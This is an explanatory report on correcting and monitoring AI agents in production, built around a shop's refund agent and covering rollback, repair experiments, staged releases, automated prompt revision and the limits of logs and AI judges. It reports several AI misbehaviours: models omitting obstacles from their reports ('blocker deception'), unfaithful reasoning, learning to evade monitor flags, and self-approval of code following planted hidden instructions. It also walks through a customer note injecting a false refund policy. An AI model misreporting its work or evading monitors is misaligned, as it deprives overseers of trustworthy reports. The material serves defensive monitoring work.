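*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that compensates automatically. RAC records the start, result and any error of each tool call in a log outside the model's context. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault seems temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the same job. If neither works, it runs the compensating action for every completed call in the log, latest first, because later actions may depend on earlier ones. To cancel a flight, for example, it takes the confirmation number from the logged result of the booking. It then adds a summary to the model's context so that the agent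 doesn't act as if the booking still existed.

In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, with the third booking rigged to fail. It was then supposed to cancel the other two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs. An ordinary agent failed all three, even when its prompt explained how to recover. But with the stronger GPT-5.4, RAC also failed all three. Three runs per problem are too few to show how dependable the method is.

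RAC gets the compensating action for each tool from the developer's settings or the tool's definition, and otherwise uses a language model to identify one. If it finds none, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is correct for an order lookup but dangerous for a payment, because RAC could report a complete rollback when the money had not been returned. A shop should reverse this default by listing the tools that only read data and treating every other tool as irreversible until someone has defined how to reverse it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends a similar classification before the agent runs, with explicit authorisation for actions that nobody can compensate.

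Compensation needs its own limits. Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM, which plans an entire task and its compensating actions in advance. They had to modify SagaLLM's published code to get it working. When they removed SagaLLM's limits and gave it an impossible scheduling task, it kept replanning and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped. Agent libOS would require separate permission for each compensation, which seems wise when the compensation is another payment.

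### The repair experiment

Rolling back helps only if the agent does better the second time. Dubey tested this on 55 runs in which the agent had stated a wrong total. The software returned each run to the last step where the agent had collected facts, gave the agent one of several messages, and let it continue. Dubey did this three times for each message and averaged the results.

| What the agent received after the rollback | Runs recovered | p-value against no message |
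|---|---|---|
| No message | 16% | |
| The name of the failed check | 45% | 0.0005 |
| The check's finding, with values | 36% | 0.019 |
| A general instruction to check again | 36% | 0.035 |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% | 0.17 |

The runs with no message are a *resampling control*, which serves the same purpose as the controls in a replay. Without this control, Dubey would have attributed all 25 recoveries to the message naming the failed check. About nine of the 55 runs would have recovered without the message, so it accounts for roughly 16 of the 25.

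Dubey compared five repair methods, including one not in the table, with the control. Making five comparisons raises the chance that one method looks good by luck, so a cautious threshold is a p-value below 0.01 instead of the usual 0.05. Only naming the failed check meets that standard.

Surprisingly, the values didn't help, even though 26 of the 55 messages with values contained the correct total. But the gap between 45% and 36% is only five runs, and Dubey compared each message only with the control. The experiment therefore doesn't show that values do harm, though it suggests that the agent mainly needed a reason to recheck a particular part of its work.

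Naming the failed check raised the success rate across all 120 runs in the collection from 52% to 73% and took about one extra model call per run. The checks hadn't flagged any correct runs, so none of those got worse.

A monitor with more false alarms could easily cancel out the benefit. Suppose 50 of a shop's 1,000 runs are wrong. Dubey's learned monitor, which caught 54% of failures and flagged 17% of healthy runs in one test, would flag 27 wrong runs and about 160 correct ones. If rollbacks corrected 45% of the flagged wrong runs but broke 10% of the flagged correct ones, the shop would gain about 12 good refunds and lose 16. The 10% is a made-up figure, so an operator should measure the real rate before letting a monitor trigger rollbacks automatically.

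Retrying also can't fix a broken tool. In a separate set of 25 live runs with five kinds of planted fault, retrying fixed only goal drift, in four of five runs. If the exchange-rate tool keeps returning 0.80, the agent will calculate 96 euros on every retry. Dubey's software therefore never retries after a tool result fails the check on its form, and escalates the run instead.

### AgentTether: rerunning with guidance

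In *AgentTether*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead waited until a run had failed, had software analyse its trace, and then reran the whole task with written guidance at the start. They allowed up to three reruns per task, and the software recorded which problems the earlier reruns had fixed.

They tested it on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The hardest tasks were in banking, where Qwen3.7-max had failed 83 of 97 on its first attempt.

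| Method | Failed banking tasks repaired, of 83 |
|---|---|
| Rerun with no feedback | 22 |
| Rerun with the benchmark's assessment of the result | 17 |
| Rerun with the agent's own reflections | 22 |
| AgentTether, guidance only | 39 |
| AgentTether, guidance and corrections during the rerun | 49 |

The full system repaired 59% of the tasks. This figure isn't comparable with Dubey's 45%, because the agents, tasks and number of attempts all differ. Within the table, an agent that reflected on its own failure did no better than one that simply tried again, and telling an agent how its result had fallen short didn't help either. On the easier retail tasks, plain reruns repaired 23 of 26 failures, leaving only three for any other method to improve on.

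Part of the difficulty is that an agent gradually stops following guidance. Zhao and colleagues checked 173 reruns for the first step where the agent broke an instruction in the guidance. Five steps in, the agent was still following all of it in 71% of the reruns. That share fell below half by step 13, and by step 8 on the banking tasks.

During the rerun, when the agent loops or nears the end without taking a required action, the software adds a reminder to the next tool result. On the banking tasks, these reminders fixed 13 tasks that guidance alone had not, but three tasks that guidance alone had fixed now failed. The software intervened an average of 29 times in those three tasks, compared with 11 in the 13 it fixed. Repeated warnings about an action that the task required seem to have made the agent replan instead of carrying it out.

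A business would have trouble copying the design directly. The benchmark scores each attempt, and the score determines whether the software reruns the task or stops. Each attempt also starts from a fresh copy of the database, but a real bank can't reopen an account as if the agent had never closed it. Full reruns suit work whose effects the operator can hold back until the end, such as a code change that waits for tests.

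### Turning a failed run into a test

Suppose the investigation of the 84-dollar refund finds that version 14 of the agent's instructions says to "refund the order total". Someone wrote that when most orders contained one item.

Before changing anything, the shop should contain the problem, which it can do by sending every return from a multi-item order to a member of staff. It should also search the log for earlier cases where the agent refunded a whole order but the customer had returned only part of it. Always-On Agents recommends linking each outside effect to the records that justified it, so that an operator who finds a bad record can list the actions that relied on it. Here, the prompt version in each log entry narrows the search to the right weeks.

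The engineer then turns the trace into a *regression test*, which checks that an old failure doesn't return. The test uses a simulated payment tool and contains the customer's message, the order record, the returns note and the policy as the agent received them, but with personal details replaced. The agent passes if it requests one refund of 48 dollars. Like a required-call test, this test shouldn't depend on the original wording or order of lookups.

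One test case is too narrow because a new instruction such as "refund only one item" would pass it. The engineer should also test a customer who returns both items and is owed 84 dollars, one who used a discount code, and one who returns two of three items.

The old version of the agent has to run the tests too. If it always refunds 84 dollars, a few correct refunds from the new version are convincing. If the old version gets the case right 80% of the time, it would get ten runs in a row right about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), so the engineer needs more than ten runs.

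The test should stay in the collection after the repair, because someone may later remove the fix. Anthropic's engineers exposed a deeper bug when they removed their workaround for the missing token. Months later, few people remember why a prompt contains an odd line, but they will find out if removing it makes the test fail.

### Choosing what to change

The shop could prevent the 84-dollar error in four places.

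| Change | What the shop would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Tell the agent to refund the price of the returned items | The model may not follow it every time |
| Tool | Have the refund tool accept item numbers and calculate the amount | It takes engineering work, and the prices must be right |
| Permission | Block refunds above the price of the returned items | It stops a wrong payment but doesn't make the right one |
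| Model | Use a stronger model that might notice the mismatch | It may change the agent's behaviour in every other case |

The tool change is the best lasting repair, because the agent no longer does the calculation it got wrong. The shop should also make the prompt change, which takes five minutes, because the old instruction is incorrect. A permission rule is a useful backstop for both. The French coat error came from an outdated rate in the tool, and no prompt or model can supply the right one. At most, a new instruction could make the agent check the rate's date and stop if it is too old.

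Changing the model is the least predictable option, because an upgrade that fixes one failure can introduce another. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this problem, which it calls "blocker deception".

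OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. This is good evidence that a prompt can correct a new model's habit without retraining. But the correction applies only where the instructions are present, so a company that uses the same model in its own software would have to write and test its own instructions.

The engineer can also easily turn the omission into a test by taking an old case, making the returns note unavailable, and checking whether the agent's final message says so. In live runs, a written check can look for failed lookups in the trace that the reply doesn't mention, although matching the two may need an AI judge.

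### Releasing the change

The next step is to test the change on old cases. The shop might use the new tests, the regression tests from earlier failures, and 300 refunds from last month that staff have confirmed as correct. These refunds should include unusual cases as well as common ones, because a change aimed at partial returns could affect exchanges or gift cards.

OpenAI does something similar at a much larger scale. It tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) found in earlier rounds. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, but a new model may misbehave in ways the monitor misses.

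Old cases can't include situations that have not come up yet, so the shop should first release the change to a small share of customers. For example, it could use the new version for cases whose numbers end in 00 to 04, which is 5% of them. All messages about a case then go to the same version. The other 95% provide a comparison from the same days, which is more reliable than comparing with last month, since returns after Christmas differ from returns in November.

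If the shop makes 500 refunds a day, the new version will handle 350 in two weeks. A new fault that affects one refund in 100 would have a 97% chance of appearing at least once in that time, but one that affects one in 1,000 would have only a 30% chance. Someone also has to notice the fault when it appears, so for these two weeks a member of staff should compare every refund by the new version (25 a day) with the order record.

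Checking whether the original error is fixed takes a separate calculation. If one refund in ten is for a partial return, the new version will handle only 35 of those in the two weeks. If the old version overpaid one partial return in ten and the change made no difference, all 35 refunds would still be correct 2.5% of the time, so a clean record would be fairly good evidence that the change worked. The shop could get an answer sooner by sending more partial returns to the new version and having staff approve each payment.

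The shop should decide in advance when to revert to the old version. For example, it might revert after any refund that exceeds the price of the returned goods, or if the share of cases the agent passes to staff doubles. People who choose the rule after seeing the results can easily explain away a bad day. The shop also has to keep the old prompt, tool and settings together, because version 14 of the prompt may not work with a refund tool that now requires item numbers. Reverting doesn't undo payments the new version made, so those need separate compensating actions.

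If the new version passes, the shop can raise its share to 25% and then to 100%, and collect a new baseline for any learned monitor.

### Prompts revised by software

An engineer can handle a few failures a week by reading traces and rewriting the prompt. Several methods use a language model to do this instead.

GEPA, published in 2025, starts with a prompt, a set of tasks and a program that scores the results. It runs the agent on a few tasks and gives another model the traces, the scores and any error messages. That model describes what went wrong and writes a revised prompt. If the revision scores better on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger set and adds it to a pool of prompts.

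GEPA keeps prompts that do best on some tasks, not only the one with the best average. Suppose one prompt gets all ordinary refunds right but only half of the partial returns, while another gets nearly all partial returns right but sometimes mishandles ordinary refunds. GEPA keeps both, and later revisions can start from either or combine them. In the GEPA paper's tests, it did better than reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself, and used up to 35 times fewer trial runs.

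Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), also from 2025, maintains a list of short lessons that the agent receives with each task, such as "check the returns note for the item number before calculating". One model reviews finished runs and proposes lessons, and another selects which to add. Ordinary code then merges them into the list, so no model rewrites the whole text.

The reason is a failure that the ACE paper calls context collapse. In one test, a model that rewrote the entire text at each update had built up 18,282 tokens of advice, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next update, the model shortened the advice to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent reached with no advice.

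AgentTether (2026) applies a related idea to reruns of a single task. Its memory records which instructions have worked and which problems remain, so that a later rerun doesn't lose an earlier fix. The full system repaired 49 of the 83 failed banking tasks, but only 29 without the memory. With the memory but without the detector trained on successful runs, it repaired 23, barely more than plain reruns. Automatic revision therefore seems to depend heavily on a good diagnosis, which the agent's own reflections did not provide.

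For the refund agent, software could draft a new instruction from the failed trace within minutes. The draft should then go through the same tests and staged release as an engineer's change. The scoring program is again the hardest part to come by, and the shop has to build it from written checks, confirmed refunds and customer complaints.

### How a correction can do harm

A revised prompt may fix only the few failures it was based on. Software makes this more likely because it can try many versions. Suppose it tests 20 prompts on the same ten cases, and each prompt's true success rate is 70%. The chance that at least one gets all ten right is about 44%. That prompt would look like a great improvement but still succeed only 70% of the time with real customers. The shop should set aside some confirmed cases that neither the engineer nor the software sees while revising the prompt, and use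 them only for the final comparison.

Corrections can also conflict. After the 84-dollar refund, someone adds "never refund more than the returned item's price" to the prompt. A month later, a customer receives a broken item and is owed the delivery charge too, but the agent refuses to pay it. Someone then adds an exception, and after a year the prompt contains forty such sentences. If each repair has a test, an engineer can simplify the prompt by deleting a sentence and checking whether any test fails.

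Learning from logs is riskier when the logs are wrong. If a tool reports success after silently ignoring a filter, the trace looks like a good run, and the software may recommend the same query to every future agent. Traces also contain text that customers wrote. A customer could add a note to a complaint falsely saying that the shop now refunds the full order after any return. If the agent complies and the customer is satisfied, a program that learns from successful runs might record the note as a lesson and tell agents to follow it for every refund.

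The shop can reduce this risk by learning only from runs whose result someone has confirmed against another source, such as the order record or the bank statement. A staff member should see the traces behind each new line of the prompt before approving it. The shop should store the identifiers of those traces with the line so that, if a trace later turns out to be corrupt, an engineer can find and remove every instruction that relied on it.

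Monitors' verdicts need similar care. A model trained on them may learn to avoid being flagged without changing its underlying behaviour, which would make the monitor less informative.

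## What logs cannot show

The refund shop can correct only the failures that someone finds. A failure may have no log entry, an entry that looks correct, or an entry whose explanation is missing or misleading. Sometimes the log is complete and accurate, but the harm appears later or somewhere else. Better monitors can't solve these problems, because they depend on the log.

### Events that nobody recorded

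Suppose a shop employee uses an AI agent on a personal account to process returns, and the agent issues refunds through the employee's browser. The payment software records the refunds under the employee's name, and the shop's agent log contains nothing about them.

Gaps can also appear inside the company's own systems. If an engineer connects a new courier tool without adding the recording code, the agent can cancel a delivery and leave no entry in the log. Dubey reports the same limit for the running-sum monitor, which has no access to tool results that bypass the recording channel. Redaction can remove evidence, such as a customer's remark about returning only one of two items.

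Unrecorded activity may be a small share of the total but unusually risky. OpenAI's monitor missed less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly in unusual local set-ups, where agents may not behave the same way as elsewhere.

The best remedy is to make it impossible to act without leaving a record. If only the payment gateway holds the key to the payment software, an agent that bypasses the gateway can't pay anyone. The agent in the employee's browser could still use the employee's password, so the shop should also investigate every refund on its bank statement that has no matching run. When a message contains sensitive text, software can run the checks, store the verdicts and then delete the message. It should mark the field as redacted, because a blank field could also mean the customer wrote nothing.

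### Plausible false values

A customer buys a 90-dollar lamp and a 30-dollar lampshade, and returns the lampshade. A warehouse worker clicks the wrong line, so the returns note lists the lamp. The agent looks up the lamp's price and refunds 90 dollars. The agent has followed the policy and its arithmetic is correct. The log accurately records everything the agent read, but nothing in it shows that the customer actually returned the lampshade.

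No monitor that reads only this log can find the error, even if it uses a stronger AI judge. If a true note and a false note produce identical logs, the monitor cannot tell them apart, so it will catch these errors only as often as it wrongly flags correct refunds.

Figures the agent invents are easier to catch because they have no source in the log. Dubey's tracing check requires every sum of money the agent states to appear in a tool result or follow from one by arithmetic. When Dubey provoked agents into making figures up, recomputing the totals caught all 26 resulting failures. In 11 of these runs the agent had invented one of the inputs, and the tracing check alone caught six. The lamp's 90 dollars would pass both checks because it comes directly from the order record.

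Such errors can be caught by checking the log against a source that doesn't contain the same mistake. A photograph of the returned item or the weight of the parcel would distinguish a lamp from a lampshade, while a second screen that reads the same warehouse database would only repeat the error. If a database may ignore misnamed filters, software can regularly send it a query whose correct answer the operator already knows. Outside checks cost money, so the shop might photograph every return above 50 dollars and a random sample of the rest.

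### Reasoning text that is missing or misleading

The operator often doesn't have the agent's reasoning text. According to Anthropic's documentation, customers only ever receive a summary of Claude's raw reasoning, and many models return an empty field by default. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that users also get only summaries of the reasoning of models such as o3. The "reason given" in the shop's log may therefore be a provider's summary of text that the shop can't inspect.

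Even the full text may not be *faithful*, meaning it may not reflect what actually produced the choice. Researchers often test this by adding a hint, such as a suggested answer, to a question and checking whether the model mentions it. Models usually choose the suggested answer and justify it, though they would often have answered differently without the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a review of this work, reports that two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged the hint only about 25% and 39% of the time, respectively. In the shop, the equivalent would be an agent that refunds the full order because of a stray remark in its prompt but gives the item's good condition as the reason.

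A convincing explanation can also be nearly the same whichever answer the model gives. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning that eight models wrote on 200 factual questions. Reasoning texts that led to opposite answers were 96% as similar to each other as those that led to the same answer. Most of the text presented relevant knowledge, and only a small part varied with the answer.

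Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, studied agents that played poker. Their actions almost always matched their stated conclusions, with mismatches in 0.7% of decisions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Their conclusions followed less reliably from their reasoning. For example, an agent might state a rule and then misapply it. An operator who checks only whether an agent's actions match its stated conclusions will miss this kind of error.

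Reasoning text is still useful evidence. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors did better with reasoning text than with actions alone. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), researchers replaced the reasoning of small agents that managed files, and the agents' actions changed with it, so the text can influence what an agent does. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research showing that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. The steps of a long currency calculation are therefore probably better evidence than a one-line reason for an easy decision. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends using other methods alongside reasoning monitoring, which misses some misbehaviour.

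This evidence may get weaker. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that reasoning text in particular will become less useful for monitoring as models become more capable.

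The best remedy is to treat the stated reason as a hypothesis and test it by changing the prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated such tests in *Would this change your answer?*. One model had invented a file name for a tool call. Its instructions required a tool call and "NO other text", and when the researchers removed that rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. Another model misdescribed what some code did in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two misleading parameters. Each investigation costs about one to two dollars. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, although the measured effect of each change is reliable.

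For routine monitoring, the shop can ignore the stated reason and check whether the agent had the evidence its action required. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) did this by replaying tool calls with their inputs and results, and found that agents may retrieve relevant information but still act without the decisive fact.

### Harm that appears later or elsewhere

The shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery, but the agent counts from the order date. A customer whose parcel took ten days to arrive asks for a refund 35 days after ordering. The agent politely refuses, and the customer gives up and shops elsewhere.

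The log contains the dates, so someone who checked them could find this error. But there is no payment to compare with a bank statement, and no complaint to start an investigation. If one wrongly refused customer in 20 complains, five complaints represent about 100 wrongful refusals. Customers who receive too much hardly ever complain, so complaints would also be a poor guide to which errors are common.

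Some harm doesn't appear in any one company's logs because it is spread across many companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, the figure would have been 0.3% (0.75²⁰). Some of the rejected applicants may have been a poor fit, so the 20% doesn't measure unfair refusals. But each firm's log would contain only one ordinary rejection for each of these applicants, and nobody could discover the pattern without combining the logs.

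Time can hide harm too, as with slow drift that no single month reveals.

The shop should follow up on outcomes, especially after the agent declines to act. Staff could review a random sample of refusals each week, using the courier's delivery dates. Every refusal should also include a way for the customer to reach a person. The shop can later link the case number to a repeat return, a disputed card payment or a product review if it has kept the log long enough.

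### Whether an AI judge shares the agent's mistakes

An AI judge could catch the miscounted 30 days, because the order and delivery dates are both in the trace. But if the judge misreads the policy the same way the agent did, it will approve the refusal.

The risk is highest when an agent reviews its own work in the same conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions such as code changes. In one test, a model was five times more likely to approve code that followed hostile hidden instructions when the code appeared as its own earlier output. When GPT-5 rated the correctness of its own code, its AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation but 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in the same response. Where the code appeared in the conversation mattered more than telling the model that it had written the code, which made little difference.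 The bias was weaker for code from other sources, so a test on a fixed set of examples can make a self-reviewing agent look more reliable than it is.

A new conversation doesn't remove every shared weakness. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. Every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than other models', even after the researchers adjusted for how easily each model accepted errors in general.

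Using a different model to check an agent's work helps somewhat. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on problems with known answers. Checking worked best when the checker came from a different model family, and it helped less when the two models' answers were more alike. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family.

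Models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly on one benchmark, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found an even larger overlap. On the items where Jev, a fast decision model, made its most confident errors, three language models from different companies repeated the error 96.0% of the time, while independent errors would have produced about 50%. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the errors too. Human ratings defined what counted as an error, and some raters may have followed conventions that no judge was told about, so part of this agreement may not reflect real mistakes.

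*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports what is probably the most relevant experiment for a team choosing a second reviewer. Song used 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in new conversations found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. But that was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from combining two models. A small, cheap model from another company did no better than Opus 4.6 as the second reviewer.

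Giving the judge new evidence may matter as much as changing the model. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that a model can usefully check its own work if it focuses on one claim, looks up a source again or recomputes a result. The shop could ask a judge from another company for the delivery date and the last day for returns, without showing it the agent's decision. Ordinary code could then compare the dates.

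### Estimating what is missed

An operator can't count missed failures directly but can estimate them in two ways.

One way to estimate a monitor's detection rate is to plant known faults. The operator copies correct runs, changes one fact in each copy, and counts how many the monitor flags. If it flags 60 of 100, its detection rate for faults of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%.

Tests with planted faults cover only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. Dubey's running sum, for example, did much worse on natural failures than on planted ones.

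The second method is to review a random sample of runs that no monitor flagged. Suppose the shop has 100,000 such runs, and staff check 300 of them against the order records and other outside sources. They find three bad runs, or 1%, so they estimate that about 1,000 of the 100,000 are bad.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only three bad runs. The 95% range is roughly 200 to 2,900 bad runs, or 0.2% to 2.9% of all runs. Rates outside that range would make the sample result surprising. If 0.2% of runs were bad, a sample of 300 would contain three or more bad runs about 2.5% of the time, and if 2.9% were bad, it would contain three or fewer about 2.5% of the time.

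The shop can use this to estimate its monitor's detection rate. If staff confirmed 500 bad runs among those the monitor had flagged in the same period, the monitor caught about 500 of 1,500, or 33%. Given the range for the missed runs, the detection rate could be from 15% to 71%. Reviewing 3,000 runs and finding 30 bad ones would narrow the estimate to about 700 to 1,400 missed failures, but at five minutes a run, the review would take 250 hours instead of 25.

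Reviewers miss errors too. If they catch only 80% of bad runs, the estimate of 1,000 should be 1,250. The shop can measure their catch rate by mixing known errors into the sample, as it does with alerts.

The sample must also represent all the unflagged runs. Suppose 10,000 of them involve large refunds and 90,000 do not, and staff review 150 from each group. If they find three bad runs among the large refunds and none among the others, the estimated total is 2% of 10,000, or 200 bad runs. Treating the 300 reviewed runs as one random sample would wrongly give 1,000. Zero is only the best guess for the second group, since the rule of three gives an upper limit of 2%, or 1,800 bad runs.

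Replacing the human reviewers with two AI judges can make the estimate of bad runs too low. Suppose one judge finds 60 bad runs, the other finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second judge has found half of the first judge's bad runs. If their mistakes are independent, it has also found about half of all bad runs, so there are about 100 in total. But judges with shared weaknesses tend to find the same runs. If 45 runs appeared on both lists, the estimate would fall to 67 even though the true number hadn't changed. The more blind spots the judges shared, the better the monitoring would look.

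### Prevention or detection

People disagree about how much effort to put into monitoring. Some would put most of the effort into narrow permissions and reversible actions instead, because detection often comes too late, as it would have for PocketOS. A key that couldn't delete live data would have protected PocketOS's database regardless of how the agent reasoned, how good the judge was or what the log missed.

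Others reply that nobody can foresee every failure, and that a rule blocks only what someone has specified. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) argues that tracking agents in use and understanding incidents afterwards are increasingly important because developers can't yet guarantee how agents will behave. Records also show where limits are needed. Railway did not extend its waiting period to deletions by programs until after the PocketOS incident, and Elastic learned from its log which outside tools its agents were using.

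The case for prevention is strongest for actions that are fast, irreversible and easy to name in advance, such as deleting a live database, because even perfect detection may leave the operator with a loss. But limits can also make an agent less effective. In one case, automatically drafted rules lowered an agent's success rate on banking tasks.

The case for detection is strongest when an agent errs within its permissions. A rule about item prices could have blocked the 84-dollar refund, but someone would first have had to realise that the agent was refunding whole orders. Permissions also can't prevent a wrongful refusal, because refusing requires no permission.

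A new agent should therefore start with narrow permissions, and the operator should use reviewed records to decide when to widen them. The refund shop could begin with a $50 limit. If staff check a random sample of 300 refunds against outside sources and find no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%. The shop could then raise the limit to $100 and review a new sample, since larger refunds may go wrong in different ways.
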